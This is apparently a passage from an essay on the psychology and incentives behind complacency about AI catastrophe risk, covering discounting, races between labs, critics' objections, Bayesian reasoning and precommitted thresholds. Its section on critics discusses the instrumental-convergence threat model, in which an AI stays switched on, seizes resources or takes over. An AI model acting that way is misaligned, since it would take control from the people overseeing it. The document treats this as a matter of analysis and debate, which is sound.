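People give a loss three years away between two-fifths and six-sevenths of the weight they give an immediate one. Someone who would give up 100 hours to prevent a disaster today should therefore give up at least 40 to prevent one in three years. Discounting at these rates can't explain why she would give up none.

But discounting depends on when people themselves expect the danger to arrive. Two-thirds of the Swedes in the 2024 survey said that uncontrollable superintelligence would never happen, and Menon and Zhang's respondents hardly changed their expectations when they read that experts expected AI to take jobs by 2026. An expert's warning that a danger is three years away doesn't make it seem nearer to people who don't believe the warning. The main thing to explain is then their disbelief, which isn't a form of discounting.

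Present bias could still matter even if the danger is close. Christiano thinks companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he expects to take at least several months and possibly a year. The burden would fall on the companies immediately, and the benefit would come later. With the β of 0.5 from the earlier example, a benefit next month counts for about half as much as an equal burden today, so people may keep postponing the pause.

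### Racing without a bias

Companies may have a simpler reason for not pausing. Christiano worries that if American companies slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. He told Patel that unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose the head of an AI company puts the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent. If her company pauses alone, it may go bankrupt, and the risk falls only to 9 per cent because its rivals carry on. If every company pauses, the risk falls to 2 per cent. She could reasonably keep going while wishing that everyone would stop. This is the same collective action problem that leads countries to spend too little on preventing pandemics, and it can arise even when everyone judges the danger correctly.

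Anthropic's behaviour fits this explanation better than the psychological one. Its senior staff describe the danger in detail, think about it every day and expect it soon, so they can't be neglecting it because it is abstract or far away. Yet the company continues to build more capable systems. Franzen reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the September warnings by calling for companies and countries to cooperate to control the pace of development, which is what one would expect from people who feel trapped in a race.

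Incentives explain less about everyone else. Most voters aren't in the race, and governments could change the rules for all the companies at once. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent of people supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The public therefore seems fairly willing to accept a slowdown, which weakens the case that a bias keeps voters from demanding new rules. The harder problem may be turning that willingness into policy.

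Christiano acknowledges that few people share his view that algorithm work should stop now. He also thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. If he is right, disagreement inside the companies matters as well as competition between them.

### Critics who reject the estimates

All of this assumes the risk is substantial, but some careful critics think it isn't. One common reason for expecting AI to seize power is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* repeats an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove a mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

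Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for expecting an AI takeover needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes one. More resources may well make most goals easier to achieve, but this doesn't show that an AI system would pursue resources so relentlessly that humanity lost control.

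Thorstad also doubts that AI will improve itself at an ever faster rate until it is vastly more intelligent than people. He told Haimes that many people who worry about the long-term future rely on this idea, even when they say they don't. They often claim that the risk of extinction is now 10 or 20 per cent a century but will fall by a factor of at least 10,000 if humanity survives the present danger. When he asks why it would fall so far, they usually answer that an extremely intelligent AI will protect everyone.

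That criticism matters most for arguments about the very distant future. Someone who wants to survive the next three years has reason to care about a 10 per cent risk whatever happens in later centuries. Rapid self-improvement is also less speculative than when Thorstad gave the interview in October 2025. Häggström now thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may be on the verge of it.

Marcus has a narrower objection. He accepts that AI carries real risks, but says he has never seen a convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every person. This is a fair criticism of the claim that everyone will die. It applies less to Christiano's warning, because Christiano's definition of a takeover includes outcomes in which people survive but no longer control their future.

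Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, objects to the numbers themselves and mocks the habit of answering a complicated question by making up a probability. In a discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one commenter suggests that many AI researchers are unworried because they distrust strong conclusions from abstract arguments when there is little direct evidence. They may apply this rule even to theories they would like to be true, and it has probably saved them from many mistakes, so calling it a bias would be unfair. But the rule works badly for a disaster that leaves no time to learn from the evidence.

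Psychology can't settle these disagreements, because a critic who has trouble picturing the danger may still have found a real gap in an argument.

### What feeling calm proves

The psychology can at least show how much feeling calm should reassure us. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk from AI is high, then notices that she isn't worried. If her feelings are a fairly good guide, her chance of feeling calm would be 30 per cent under a high risk and 95 per cent under a low one.

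Suppose that, of 1,000 people in her position, 200 face a high risk and 800 a low one. Sixty of the 200 feel calm, and so do 760 of the 800. Of the 820 calm people, 60, or about 7 per cent, face a high risk. Feeling calm is therefore good evidence of safety, and she should lower her estimate from 20 per cent to 7.

Now suppose the biases are real, and people have a 90 per cent chance of feeling calm even when the risk is high. Then 180 of the 200 people at high risk feel calm, along with the same 760 of the other 800. Of the 940 calm people, 180 face a high risk, or about 19 per cent. Her calm is almost no evidence about her risk, so she should stay close to her original estimate.

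| How good a guide feelings are | Chance of calm if risk is high | Chance of calm if risk is low | Chance that risk is high, for someone calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 30% | 95% | 7% |
| Poor, because of bias | 90% | 95% | 19% |

Learning about the bias removes a reason to feel safe, but it doesn't provide a reason to think the risk is higher than 20 per cent. Someone who had lowered her estimate to 7 per cent because she felt calm should raise it back to 19. But Carlsmith mentions that Thorstad once put the risk at about one in five million, and later thought even that was too high. Someone who reached such a figure from the arguments alone has no reason to change it when she learns that people feel too calm.

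The same bias makes alarm a less reliable sign of high risk. In the first case, 140 of the 200 people at high risk feel alarmed, and so do 40 of the 800 at low risk, so an alarmed person has a 78 per cent chance of being at high risk. In the second, only 20 of the 200 feel alarmed, while the number alarmed at low risk is still 40, so the chance falls to 33 per cent. Frightening films and headlines would lower the chance further by alarming more of the people at low risk.

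A similar calculation shows that the absence of disasters so far should give little reassurance. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses whether sending new weapons to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. Suppose there is an even chance that every new weapon carries a 2 per cent risk of this and an even chance that none carries any risk. After three weapons without a nuclear attack, the chance that the risk is real has fallen only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. Under the same assumptions about new AI models, the chance that each release carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster would still be about 35 per cent after thirty releases without one.

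### Written forecasts and thresholds

Since feelings are a poor guide in either direction, people should base their preparations on a considered estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent should probably do more than she feels inclined to, while someone who thinks it is one in five million may not need to do anything.

Writing an estimate down makes it easier to check. Carlsmith describes a limit on how much people should expect their own estimates to rise. If their beliefs are consistent, their estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think they are to hold each one. They should therefore see at most a 1 in 2 chance that their estimate will double, and at most a 1 in 10 chance that it will grow tenfold.

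Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI at 2 per cent, but thinks there is an even chance that next year's models will impress them enough to raise their estimate to 10 per cent. Their estimate should already be at least 5 per cent, because half of 10 is 5. If they think they would only be overreacting to the new models, they can write that down and decide now what evidence would justify a higher figure.

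This check works badly for tiny probabilities, which people can't judge precisely. Carlsmith's example is the chance that the next American president will be a potato. He also warns against keeping a bad estimate for the sake of consistency, and says that someone who realises her old figure was much too low should admit the mistake.

Forecasts could also replace some of the public argument. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a debate with money at stake. Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and Alexander agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Instead, they could each write down what they expect AI to do in the next two years and compare the results.

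Some evidence suggests that people can learn to forecast better. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved accuracy scores by 6 to 11 per cent in a four-year tournament on world politics. Those forecasters found out fairly soon whether they were right. Although nobody will be able to score a forecast of human extinction, people can score forecasts of the steps that might lead to it, such as when AI will first complete a particular task without help.

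Forecasts don't help if people ignore them when the time comes to act. A *threshold* agreed in advance specifies what people will do if something happens, for example that a company will stop training a model if the model can break into a well-defended network. People choose the threshold before the sacrifice becomes immediate, so it should help with the kind of discounting that makes a government cancel its own plan. A threshold also makes it harder to decide afterwards that an alarming ability wasn't alarming. Carlsmith notes that people quickly get used to machines doing things that once seemed frightening.

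Commitments of this kind have worked in ordinary life. In a study published in 2004, Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi let employees commit in advance to saving part of their future pay rises. Those who joined increased their savings from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay in 40 months, though these volunteers may have been unusually keen to save. In 2011, Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported a randomised test in which a company's letters about flu vaccination invited some employees to write down the date and time they planned to go. This raised the vaccination rate modestly, from 33 per cent to about 37 per cent.

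Roy-Stang and Davies suggest further remedies for teams that develop or regulate AI. A company could require its developers to list several possible dangers before choosing which safety measures to work on, so that they don't stop at the first ones that come to mind. Officials could receive policy options in different orders, because people remember the first and last items on a list best. Experiments support some of their other suggestions, though none of these experiments was about AI catastrophe. Showing people graphs of probabilities, or letting them draw repeated samples, makes them less likely to ignore how common something is, and reminding them to consider whether a claim is true helps them judge its accuracy.

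Uncertainty about dates is not a good reason to put off choosing thresholds, because a threshold depends on what AI can do rather than on when it can do it. According to Ord's interview, one of the common mistakes about AI timelines is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

But thresholds can't fix the incentives by themselves. A company that stops at its own threshold loses ground to rivals that have none, and its managers will be tempted to change the rule. Savers and people who plan a vaccination don't face this problem, so those studies are a better guide to what individuals can do than to how companies in a race will behave. For companies, the threshold would have to bind their competitors too, and somebody outside the race would have to enforce it.
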